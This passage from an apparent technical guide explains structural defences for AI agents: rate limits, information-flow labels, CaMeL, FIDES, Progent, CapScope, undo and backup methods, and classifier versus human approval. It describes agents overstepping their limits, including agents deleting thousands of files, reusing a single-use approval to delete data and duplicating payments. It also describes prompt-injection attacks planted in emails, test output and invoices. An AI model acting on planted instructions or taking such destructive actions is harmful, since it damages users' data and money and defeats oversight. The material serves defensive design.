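| Live cloud account | Read filtered logs; list servers and volumes | Disclosure of personal data that the filter misses |
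| Email account | Send a standard confirmation to the stored address | Unnecessary confirmations |

Restricting a tool's inputs matters as much as choosing which tools to provide. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared its own system, which checks inputs, with a defence that only removes tools an agent doesn't seem to need. The tool-removal defence let more attacks through and reduced the agent's completed work more. It had to either remove a tool along with its legitimate uses or leave every misuse of that tool possible.

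The redesign requires someone to write and maintain the narrow tools, and the agent can no longer make a repair that nobody foresaw. When a new kind of fault damages the bookings, an employee has to fix them or build another tool. The restrictions are also useless if the agent can bypass them with a general-purpose tool such as a shell.

### Hard limits

The "correct arrival time" tool is harder to make safe than the cancellation tool, because its program can't tell which arrival time is right. The company can still limit how many times the agent gets it wrong. If the tool changes at most r records per minute, and the company ends the agent's access t minutes after the first wrong change, the number of wrong records N is bounded:

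N ≤ r × t

If an agent can change at most 20 records per minute and its access is revoked within 30 minutes, it can damage at most 20 × 30 = 600 records. This maximum holds regardless of why the agent made the changes.

The 30 minutes have to include the time it takes to notice the error. If the wrong changes start at 10 p.m., an employee notices at 8 a.m. and revoking access takes another 30 minutes, the agent has had 630 minutes and the bound rises to 12,600 records. A cap on the total number of corrections limits the damage even if nobody is watching. If the company normally makes fewer than 50 corrections a day, it can have the tool stop after 100 until an employee resets it. The agent can then damage at most 100 records between resets.

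Such a bound is only as good as the way the software counts:

- It has to count records, not calls, if one call can change several records.
- All copies of the agent have to share one counter, which the agent can't reset.
- Revoking access has to end sessions that are already open and cancel changes that are waiting in a queue.
- The limit has to apply to any 60 seconds. If the counter restarts with each minute on the clock, a 30-minute period can overlap 31 clock minutes and allow 620 changes.

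A spending limit works the same way. If the cloud provider lets the test account run at most ten servers, each costing a dollar an hour, a runaway agent can spend at most $240 a day on them. This removes one of the catastrophic losses in the company's table, a bill larger than its cash.

Hard limits help most when each error is tolerable and only the total would be catastrophic. They help much less against disclosure. A limit of 20 records per minute still allows the agent to disclose the address of a guest in hiding, and that single disclosure can be catastrophic.

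The company can also attach the limit to the permission for a single task. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) calls such a permission a lease. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two documents and then file one report in a named code repository. The lease covers one report in that repository and expires once the agent files it. A second report, or a report filed elsewhere, needs a new lease.

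### Control by the origin of information

A permission defines what an agent may do, but not why. The booking company might later want an agent that reads guests' emails and answers them freely. That agent needs permission to send email, and a message it reads may tell it to send something to a stranger. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that plant instructions in material an agent will read.

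Information-flow control addresses the problem by attaching labels to data and carrying them along wherever the data goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records who could have written it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result may go only to people who could read both, and anyone who could have written either could have influenced it:

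- readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
- writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose the agent combines a guest's complaint, which the guest and the staff may read, with the guesthouse's private reply, which the guesthouse and the staff may read. Only the staff may read the result. Before each tool call, software outside the model checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow an email only if every recipient may read its contents, and a payment only if nobody untrusted could have influenced the decision to pay.

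A language model mixes everything it reads, so the software can't tell which sentence in a long conversation led to a particular tool call. The call therefore has to carry the labels of the whole conversation. Once the agent has read a stranger's email, every later action counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues tested the effect with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, some with planted instructions in the data. Adding labels and checks to an ordinary agent cut its completion of the Slack tasks from 93% to 20%, even without an attack. More useful designs keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

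### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, has a model write the whole plan before any outside text arrives. Suppose the manager asks it to summarise the latest email from Casa Lima, a guesthouse, and send the summary to Marta, who works for the booking company.

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and nothing else. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the latest email from Casa Lima, summarise it, and send the summary to Marta.
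2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable, a named container, and the planning model never reads the contents.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with its origin and permitted readers, which it takes from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks that the policy allows Marta to receive data with this label.

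If the email contains a planted instruction to forward the guest list, the second model may well follow it. The worst it can do is write a bad summary, because it has no tools and the program has no step that opens the guest list. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities". These are tags on data, unlike the booking link, which is a right that somebody holds.

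The guarantee is that text from outsiders can't add a tool call to the plan and that no value goes directly to a person whom its label excludes. This assumes that the interpreter works correctly, that the labels and policies are right, and that the agent can act only through the interpreter. If the plan contains a choice, such as "if the guest asks for a late arrival, change the time", outside text can still affect which branch runs, but the planning model wrote both branches in advance.

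Much lies outside this guarantee:

- **The request can be mistaken.** If the manager asks the agent to cancel all June bookings and meant July, the plan cancels the June bookings and every check passes.
- **The planning model can misread a correct request.** The interpreter then carries out the wrong plan faithfully.
- **The content can be false.** An email can lead the second model to leave out the one fact that Marta needed.
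- **The labels can be wrong from the start.** If the manager pastes a stranger's text into her request, the software treats it as her own words.
- **Actions can reveal information.** Someone who can observe which branch ran, or in what order the agent made its calls, may infer something about data he can't read. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated such leaks themselves.

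CaMeL therefore protects mainly against attackers, while many irreversible harms come from honest mistakes. Fixing the plan in advance would prevent some of those too, because the agent couldn't improvise a deletion when it met an unexpected error. But a coding agent's work is largely responding to unexpected errors, and nobody can plan a repair before finding the fault.

### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation less trusted, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the data, or have a separate model that has no tools answer a question about it. If the model has to read the data itself, it can open the variable,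 but the software then labels the conversation untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

Costa and colleagues also describe a compromise for decisions that depend on outside text. The separate model may answer only yes or no, for instance to whether an email asks for a meeting, and the policy may accept this answer because a single yes or no can't carry an instruction. This is reasonable for a calendar entry but risky for an irreversible action, because an attacker who writes the email also controls the answer. If the question is whether a guest wants to cancel, a false "yes" is enough to trigger the cancellation.

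Progent, by Shi and colleagues, checks each tool call against a list of rules about the tool's name and inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It does this without labeling data. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request. If the manager asks the agent to correct the arrival time of booking 4471, the rules might allow the agent only to read that booking and change its arrival time.

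The agent often learns during a task that it needs other rights, so the model may propose new rules. Ordinary software then compares the old rules, P, with the proposed ones, P′. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that P allows. The software adopts P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones blocked. To check this, the software uses a solver, a program that searches for a call satisfying the new rules but not the old ones and can establish that none exists. If P′ allows even one new call, such as changing booking 4472, the proposal goes to an approver. The approver can be a person or a setting that accepts or refuses every such proposal.

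| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software checks | The labels on data, at each call in a plan fixed in advance | The labels on each action and its data | The tool's name and inputs |
| Can the model that chooses actions read outside text? | No | Yes, but it then loses the right to take consequential actions | Yes |
| What outside text can't do | Add a call to the plan | Trigger an action that the policy reserves for trusted information | Widen the rules without approval |
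| What a company has to change | Rebuild the agent | Replace the part of the agent that plans | Insert a module between the agent and its tools |

Progent is the easiest to add to an existing agent but gives the weakest guarantee about data. If the rules allow the agent to email Marta, they don't prevent a planted instruction from changing the email's contents. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs. The rules also have to be correct, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that writing them by hand is error-prone.

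### What the defences cost in completed work

Each system's designers tested it on AgentDojo, and the table gives the share of tasks that the agents completed. The FIDES figures come from runs without attacks and are simple averages of the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

| Defence | Agent's model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | 84% | 77% | None succeeded within its threat model |
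| FIDES | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | None succeeded |
| FIDES | o1 | 84% | 61% | Costa and colleagues ran the attacks with GPT-4o |
| Progent | GPT-4o | No overall figure | "Maintained", according to Shi and colleagues | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% |

Readers can't rank the defences from these rows, because the models and policies differ. The CaMeL figures come from a summary by Narisetty and colleagues, who also report that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so each task costs more to run.

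The averages for FIDES conceal large differences between kinds of work. These are the results with o1, the stronger of the two models:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70% | 48% | 65% |
| Travel | 82% | 75% | 68% |
| Banking | 96% | 38% | 56% |
| Slack | 88% | 17% | 54% |

FIDES reduced task completion only slightly in office work but by about 40 percentage points in banking. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. It does in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but in only 5% of the office tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling the payment it describes. The checks are designed to block these tasks because, as in an attack, outside text determines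 where the money goes.

A better model can therefore recover only part of the loss. Moving from GPT-4o to o1 raised FIDES's average by about 11 points, largely because o1 handled the variables more reliably, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids. To get such a task done, the company has to trust the file's source or ask a person.

The security results also need some caution, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline, but a company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know which attacks it will face. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a payment suspicious by its size, without opening the untrusted description, and changed the password. The system allowed the change because it treated payment amounts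 as trusted, since none of the benchmark's attacks altered them.

Shi and colleagues measured Progent's 1.0% attack success rate with the approver set to accept every proposed expansion of the agent's rights, to represent a careless user. In that setting, comparing the old and new rules blocks nothing. The low rate therefore depends on the model having written good rules, and it is weaker evidence for Progent's formal guarantee than it seems. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, which would make careful review more realistic than it is for an agent that asks about every action. The person can still make a mistake, so Progent combines a structural barrier with a probabilistic safeguard when the agent gains rights.

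### Tests with attackers who know the defence

AgentDojo's attacks are older than the defences, whereas a real attacker can study a defence before choosing an attack. Narisetty and colleagues recount how another group adapted its attacks to each of twelve defences. Earlier reports showed almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Those defences relied on recognising malicious text or on training the model to ignore it, and Narisetty and colleagues asked whether a defence that restricts actions would better withstand adapted attacks.

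The researchers tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Over three rounds, the standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack the researchers wrote specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The tailored attack did no better than the standard ones, so it may have been weak, and the researchers tried only one template on one model. They say the result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat but doesn't establish that they are.

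### Separate rights for separate coding agents

A coding task often involves several agents, with one assigning work to the others. If they all share one set of rights, an agent that only needs to run tests can also edit the program, because the overall task requires editing. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope to give each agent its own rights.

Before any agent opens a file, a model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Software turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on the agents' rights. When one agent hands work to another, it can pass on only rights within this limit, and the software checks every tool call against the rights of the agent that made it. Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction to change a security key in the output of a test. The agent that reads the output may run tests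 but not edit the program, so its attempt to change the key fails.

Bouras and colleagues planted instructions in five places across five repair tasks, in 300 runs total. With CapScope, the agent carried out the planted action in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under each of three other arrangements. The agent completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with each of the others. Dividing up the rights therefore had little effect on how many repairs the agent completed on these tasks, although five small Python repairs are a narrow sample.

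CapScope doesn't keep data confidential, because an agent that may read one file and write another can copy data between them. Its limit on commands is also weaker than it seems, because a permitted test command runs the project's own code, which can do things that the agent's other tools can't. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that a sandbox is still necessary.

### When the record of who said what gets lost

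Systems that derive permissions from the user's request must distinguish the user's words from other text. This can be difficult in long sessions, because when a conversation approaches the model's maximum input length, the software has a model summarize the earlier part. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) recorded 1,108 of these automatic summaries in two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the software placed the summary where a message from the user would go. The summary may contain text from a stranger's document, and a system that treats it as the user's request can grant permissions the user never asked for.

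The problem arises when Progent writes new rules during a session to make the agent more useful. Progent normally writes its initial rules once per session. Fei and colleagues found that if these rules stay fixed, the agent completes only 7 of 60 second tasks in the same session. It completed 41 when Progent wrote new rules for each request. But after a compression, Progent based the new rules on the summary. Attacks it had previously blocked then succeeded in 31 of 100 trials, nearly as many as the 33 without any defence.

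Better summaries would not fully solve this, because a forged invoice can look exactly like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that judges by text alone. Let p_L be the chance that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of text differ statistically. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable, and the system then accepts forgeries exactly as often as genuine records.

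The remedy is to give the two parts of the system different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the part that grants permissions receives only the user's messages, each with a cryptographic mark that the software adds on arrival. If a message is missing or altered, the system grants no permissions. In 40 attacked runs with this change, no attacker's action went through. An attacker may still make the system refuse legitimate work. And if the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the invoice names, the request doesn't establish which account is correct, so the company has to verify where the invoice came from.

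### How much usefulness to give up

Both Santos-Grueiro and Zheng's team have proposed finer rules that let untrusted text influence part of an action without controlling the rest. In IntentCap, the system from Zheng's team, a document may supply the text of a report, but only the user may choose where the report goes. The team replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted none of the unsafe ones. When the team treated all sources alike, the checks accepted 94% of the events they should have refused. These preliminary results come from recorded events, and the team has not yet tested IntentCap against an attacker who adapts to it.

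Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, applies the idea to coding. The agent may learn from an error log which file failed, but nothing in the log can mark a change as approved or cause the agent to repeat an action. In 400 coding runs, he observed no action that got around these rules, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. Both results matter, because an agent that did nothing would also have broken no rules. The security rules don't account for all of the other 169 runs, because he also counts malformed calls as failures.

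The right choice depends on what an agent reads and what it has to do. For the booking company's coding agent, separate accounts and narrow tools should come first, because they contain the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks and leave it free to improvise in the test account. Labels better suit an agent that answers guests' emails, because it reads strangers' text all day and takes only a few kinds of action. Often, though, the email itself will be the reason to act, such as a request to cancel a stay, and FIDES handles this case worst. The agent can reply by asking the sender to use the cancellation link in the original confirmation, which an impostor won't have, so the agent needs no authority to cancel stays itself.

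## Keeping an agent's actions recoverable

After the redesign, the booking company's agent still has some authority over live data through the website's code. The company can limit the damage by giving each remaining action a recovery path: the steps, saved state and permissions someone needs to undo its effects. The "cancel duplicate booking" tool already has one because it keeps the cancelled record.

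### Five ways to make an action reversible

Each of these methods postpones the moment when the earlier state disappears.

| Method | What survives | Who can restore it | When the option expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion: the system hides the data or moves it to a recycle bin | The data itself | Anyone with the right to take it out of the bin | When a clean-up program or a person empties the bin |
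| Snapshot before a change | A copy of the whole volume at one moment | Anyone who can read the snapshot and write to the volume | When the retention period ends |
| Versioned storage | Every earlier version of a file or record | Anyone who can read old versions and save new ones | When a rule on age or number discards the version |
| Staged change: the agent edits a copy | The original | Anyone who can discard the edited copy | When someone puts the copy into service |
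| Delayed execution: the command waits in a queue | The original | Anyone who can cancel the command | When the waiting time ends |

Only staging and delay help against disclosure, because nobody has yet read an email that is still a draft or still in the queue.

Soft deletion has an advantage over a deletion queue because it takes the data out of use immediately, so the website breaks and staff find out. A queued deletion has no effect until the waiting period ends, so the company has to notify somebody before then.

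Versioned storage can lose old versions of a file faster than its owner expects. If the system keeps only the ten latest versions, an agent stuck in a loop can save the file ten times in a minute and push out the last good one. A rule that keeps versions based on their age, rather than their number, avoids this problem.

Loading a snapshot, like restoring an old version of a file, erases later work. If the company used last night's snapshot to repair fifty garbled bookings, it would also lose every booking made today. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this problem on changes to the software around an agent. A program had to undo one change and keep a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks. Saving only the values that the first change touched worked in all 300 when the two changes affected different parts of the system, but in only 159 when they affected the same part. The company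 can instead load the snapshot onto a spare volume and copy back only the fifty bookings, though an employee will have to check any that a guest has changed since.

### When a saved copy is enough

A saved copy is useful only if someone detects the damage before the copy expires. Let T be the time the company keeps each copy, a the age of the last good copy when the damage happens, and D the time until someone notices. The company can recover only if

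a + D < T

The restore itself can take longer, provided that staff first stop the copy from expiring.

Suppose the company makes a backup at 2 a.m. every night and keeps each one for seven days. At noon on 1 June, a faulty update blanks the arrival times of all the September bookings. The last good backup, made ten hours earlier, will expire at 2 a.m. on 8 June, so somebody has to notice within 6 days and 14 hours. But nobody opens a September booking until noon on 11 June, when an employee finds the blanks. The backup program has worked correctly every night, but the company only has the backups from 5 to 11 June, and the arrival times are blank in all seven.

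Keeping copies for 30 days would have saved the arrival times. It would also have kept guests' records for a month after the company had promised to erase them, so the company has to include the extra month in its promise. Faster detection avoids that conflict. A nightly count of bookings without an arrival time would have revealed the jump within a day. But such checks only find damage that somebody thought to count, so the retention period also has to allow for slower discovery. Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that people may take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake.

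The agent must also have no control over the copy or the settings that govern it. An agent that can't delete backups but can cut their retention period from seven days to one can still get them deleted by the next morning. Permission to empty the recycle bin or shorten a delay creates the same problem.

Finally, someone must test the restore before it is needed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback may need the earlier configuration, matching versions of the tools and steps for converting between versions, as well as the old data. If the company has changed its database layout since the backup, the current website may be unable to read the restored data.

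There is little evidence on how often recovery works for agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state, found rollback mechanisms in 27 of them and no measurements of recovery. Database engineers, by contrast, routinely measure how much recent work a restore loses and how long it takes. *UndoBench* (2026) proposes using 36 fault scenarios to test how well agents recover, separately from how well they do the task.

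### A television season and 48,000 files

Two losses reported in the autumn of 2026 show how hard it can be to tell from outside which of these conditions failed.

The Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of the competition show *The Challenge*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the season. TV4 disputes this. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, and its programme director then said that no agent had acted independently and that the main problem was the failure of Mastiff's backup. Later that day TV4 said it had investigated and blamed "the human factor". The raw footage survived, and Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season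 was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027 so that editors could cut the season again.

The claim that an agent was involved comes from anonymous sources, but TV4, which commissioned the show, said in a statement that the backup failed. Who deleted the season matters little for recovery. If the backup had quietly stopped running, a practice restore would have shown this before the deletion. If the deletion also removed the backup, the copy was stored in the wrong place, and a practice restore would have succeeded right up to the accident. TV4 hasn't published enough to show which happened.

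Even less is certain about the other case. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported on 25 September that a developer had lost 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The number, the time and the agent's role all come from the developer's own Reddit post, which has since disappeared. If the account is right, the agent deleted about 470 files per second, too fast for anyone to step in. If the files were gone for good, it was probably because no current copy existed beyond the agent's reach. Slow detection is a less likely cause, since it is hard to overlook 48,000 files disappearing from a project in use.

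### Sagas: a compensating step for every step

A backup can restore the company's own data but can't cancel a hotel room that an agent has booked with somebody else. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for such tasks in 1987, which they called a saga. It divides a long task into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and pairs each with a compensating step, C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs the compensating steps for everything already done, in reverse order:

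Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The agents book the outward flight, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the return flight, in that order. If the Cologne hotel is full, the software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outward flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

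Even if every cancellation succeeds, the airline may keep a fee, and the Berlin hotel may have turned another guest away while it held the room. A compensating step can also fail, for instance if the deadline for free cancellation has passed. *Always-On Agents* objects that SagaLLM assumes every step has a compensating one. A designer can reduce the damage by scheduling steps that have no compensating step last. For example, the booking company should send its confirmation email only after the payment and the reservation have both succeeded.

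SagaLLM also keeps a record, outside the language model, of what the agents have done and which steps depend on which. One of Chang and Geng's tests shows why this is useful. Several friends were driving to a wedding when an accident tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1, one of four models that planned without SagaLLM, sent a driver to the airport at 1:05 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. A model that loses track of completed steps like this can't choose the right ones to compensate.

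The tests provide little evidence about the compensation itself. They compared schedules for four planning problems without reporting success rates, and no hotel or airline had to cancel anything. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, yet they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible but coarse.

### STRATUS: no action without an undo

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because its agents made real changes to emulated cloud systems. The system repairs faults in cloud services and refuses any action that can't be undone. Where possible, it replaces a destructive command with a recoverable one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

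A repair attempt can contain up to 20 commands and proceeds as follows:

1. The software records the current state and its severity.
2. One agent carries out the repair. No other agent may change anything during this time.
3. The software measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise an undo program reverses the changes, starting with the latest, and the repairing agent can try something else.

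Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, breaches of the service's promised performance, and lost capacity. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a repair raises the severity from 15 to 30, so the undo program brings it back to 15. In another, the severity rises from 12 to 18 partway through the repair but ends at 9, so the repair stays in place.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It solved 9 of 13 repair problems on one and 9 of 18 on the other. On the 13 problems, they also switched parts of the system off:

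| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts, each starting from the state the last one left | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts, with an undo after each failure | 9 of 13 |

Retrying was almost useless without undo, presumably because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. The increase from three to nine is large, even though there were only thirteen problems. The result on the other benchmark is less convincing. In eight of its problems, STRATUS restarted the failing parts one after another, which worked because a restart cleared the artificial faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a restart wouldn't clear many real faults.

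The guarantee covers only what the severity score measures. If an agent clears a full disk by removing old guest records, an alert disappears, the severity falls and the software keeps the change. The records would still be on the backup volume, but nothing would prompt anyone to fetch them before that volume is emptied. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt, so customers may still suffer while the severity is at 30. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive commands and that effects on outside systems can't be perfectly undone.

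### Why rewinding an agent doesn't undo its actions

Many agent products save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation and working state, and let the user rewind to one of them. Rewinding restores the agent's own records but doesn't reverse actions it has already taken in outside systems, such as a bank, an email server or a cloud provider. The agent may then repeat those actions.

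*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob. The agent attaches a reference number to the payment so that the bank can recognise and ignore a repeated request. The transfer succeeds, but then a faulty reply from another service crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent makes the payment again. An ordinary program would resend the same reference number, but the language model writes a new one, so the bank treats the request as a second payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. If Bob controls the service that sent the faulty reply, he can cause the crash on purpose.

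In a test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission the agent has already used. In both trials of this, an agent reused a manager's single-use approval to delete a different customer's data. The server had checked that the approval was genuine but not whether someone had used it before. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it refused every attempt.

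The experiment used one model and few trials, so it doesn't justify Zheng and colleagues' claim that agents "inevitably" write different requests after a restore. However, users of all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed had reported related problems, such as emails going out twice. Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions, kept outside the agent, that returns the recorded result when the agent repeats a request and blocks a request that has changed in substance. They haven't built it, and it relies on another language model to tell repeated requests from changed ones. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) provides a similar repair and checks the behaviour of five frameworks. For refunds, the booking company can more simply have its own software build the reference number from the booking number. A second attempt then always carries the same reference, and the bank ignores it.

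Agents also repeat actions when nobody rewinds them. Some agents write blocks of code that make several changes, and when a block fails halfway, they rewrite it and run it again. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 143 such failures by ten models in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. In 30 of them, the agent's attempt to recover did harm that remained at the end of the run. The estimated rate after weighting the sample is 24.6%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, such as an order, and the rest deleted users' data or made a wrong change. A rule that looks for repeated calls found only 41% of the harm.

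An agent that has misread the situation is poorly placed to repair it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts a user's story about Google's Gemini CLI, from a post that is no longer available. The agent tried to create a folder, failed, and then moved the user's files to the nonexistent folder, destroying them one by one. It took the empty original folder as a sign of success. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in the nonexistent folder. Vanlightly argues that recovery should rely on systems and people outside the agent, and Trofimov and Novikov's figures support this.

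### Approval and classifiers before the irreversible step

If an action cannot be made reversible, a company may require it to pass a probabilistic safeguard first, usually human approval or an action classifier. Recent figures show how often each fails.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they read some of what it shows them. But 62% have at some point switched off all permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

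Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. An outside firm paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and partway through each session the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Approval fatigue lowered the refusal rate from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, a classifier that reviews each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

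Using human review and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15%). The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, which is a reason for some caution about the figures. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read at least the first few requests more carefully. Anthropic also reports that among real sessions flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different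 work.

The classifier's error rate depends heavily on the commands:

- It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic, as the company reported earlier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.
- After improvements, it missed 7% of the artificial attacks devised by Apollo Research, a safety organisation.
- In an outside stress test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, it missed 81%, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of the risky changes were edits to files within the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier.

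Anthropic examined 52 real actions, and in most of the misses the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history, and more computing power won't settle what a vague instruction permits.

Even an 89% catch rate is too low to protect against a loss that a company can't survive. If an agent sends ten dangerous commands and the classifier's misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

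### A hold compared with a prompt

Suppose the booking company's cloud provider keeps every deleted volume for seven days, regardless of who deleted it or why. The hold begins without anyone having to notice the request or judge whether the command is dangerous. As long as the servers enforce the hold and the agent can't shorten it, it is a structural barrier for that week, because no command can erase the bookings. After that, the bookings survive only if someone has noticed that they are missing.

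A confirmation prompt also relies on a person, but she has to recognise the danger from one line of text, in the middle of other work and perhaps after fifty harmless requests. With the hold, she has a week to act, and she can see that the website has stopped taking bookings. She has to step in only after something has visibly gone wrong, so harmless deletions don't wear out her attention.

A hold loses this advantage if someone can skip it. If staff have an "erase now" button, they will learn to press it whenever storage runs short. A second route with no delay is just as bad. At PocketOS, the deletion command bypassed the dashboard's 48-hour wait. The company can reserve early erasure for a credential that neither the agent nor the staff use in daily work. It then pays for an extra week of storage, and it has to include that week when it promises a guest a date for erasing her data.

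Holds work less well for messages. A confirmation for a guest who arrives tonight can't wait a week, and a ten-minute delay helps only if somebody reads the queue in that time. A disclosure also breaks nothing that staff would see, because the website runs normally both during the hold and after the guest list goes out.

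## Proving that a harmful state cannot be reached

A seven-day hold protects the bookings only if no sequence of commands gets around it. Testers can try some sequences, but an agent that sends a thousand commands a day will soon send one that nobody has tried. For a small system with fixed rules, the company can prove that no sequence of any length leads to the loss. The proof depends on assumptions, as any structural barrier does, so the company also has to check that they are true of the real system.

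### A proof about five states

A transition system consists of a set of states, a starting state and a list of transitions, which are the single steps that lead from one state to another. A state is reachable if some sequence of transitions leads to it from the starting state. To prove that a harmful state is unreachable, an analyst looks for an invariant, which is a statement that meets three conditions:

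- It is true in the starting state.
- If it is true before a transition, it is still true afterwards.
- It is false in the harmful state.

Such a statement is true at the start and after every transition, so the system never enters the harmful state.

Suppose the booking company keeps its bookings in at most four places, counting the live database as one. Let n be the number of places that still hold the bookings. This gives five states, from n = 4 down to n = 0, where the live data and all copies are gone. The service starts at n = 3, with the live database, a nightly backup and an outside copy. In this version the agent manages all the copies itself, but a small program, the gate, checks each of its requests. There are two commands:

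- **Copy** raises n by 1. It needs an existing copy and a free place, so n must be 1, 2 or 3.
- **Delete** lowers n by 1. The gate allows it only if n is at least 2.

The invariant is n ≥ 1. It is true at the start, because n is 3. Copying raises n, so it can't make the invariant false. Deleting happens only when n is at least 2, so it leaves at least 1. The state n = 0 is therefore unreachable, whatever commands the agent sends.

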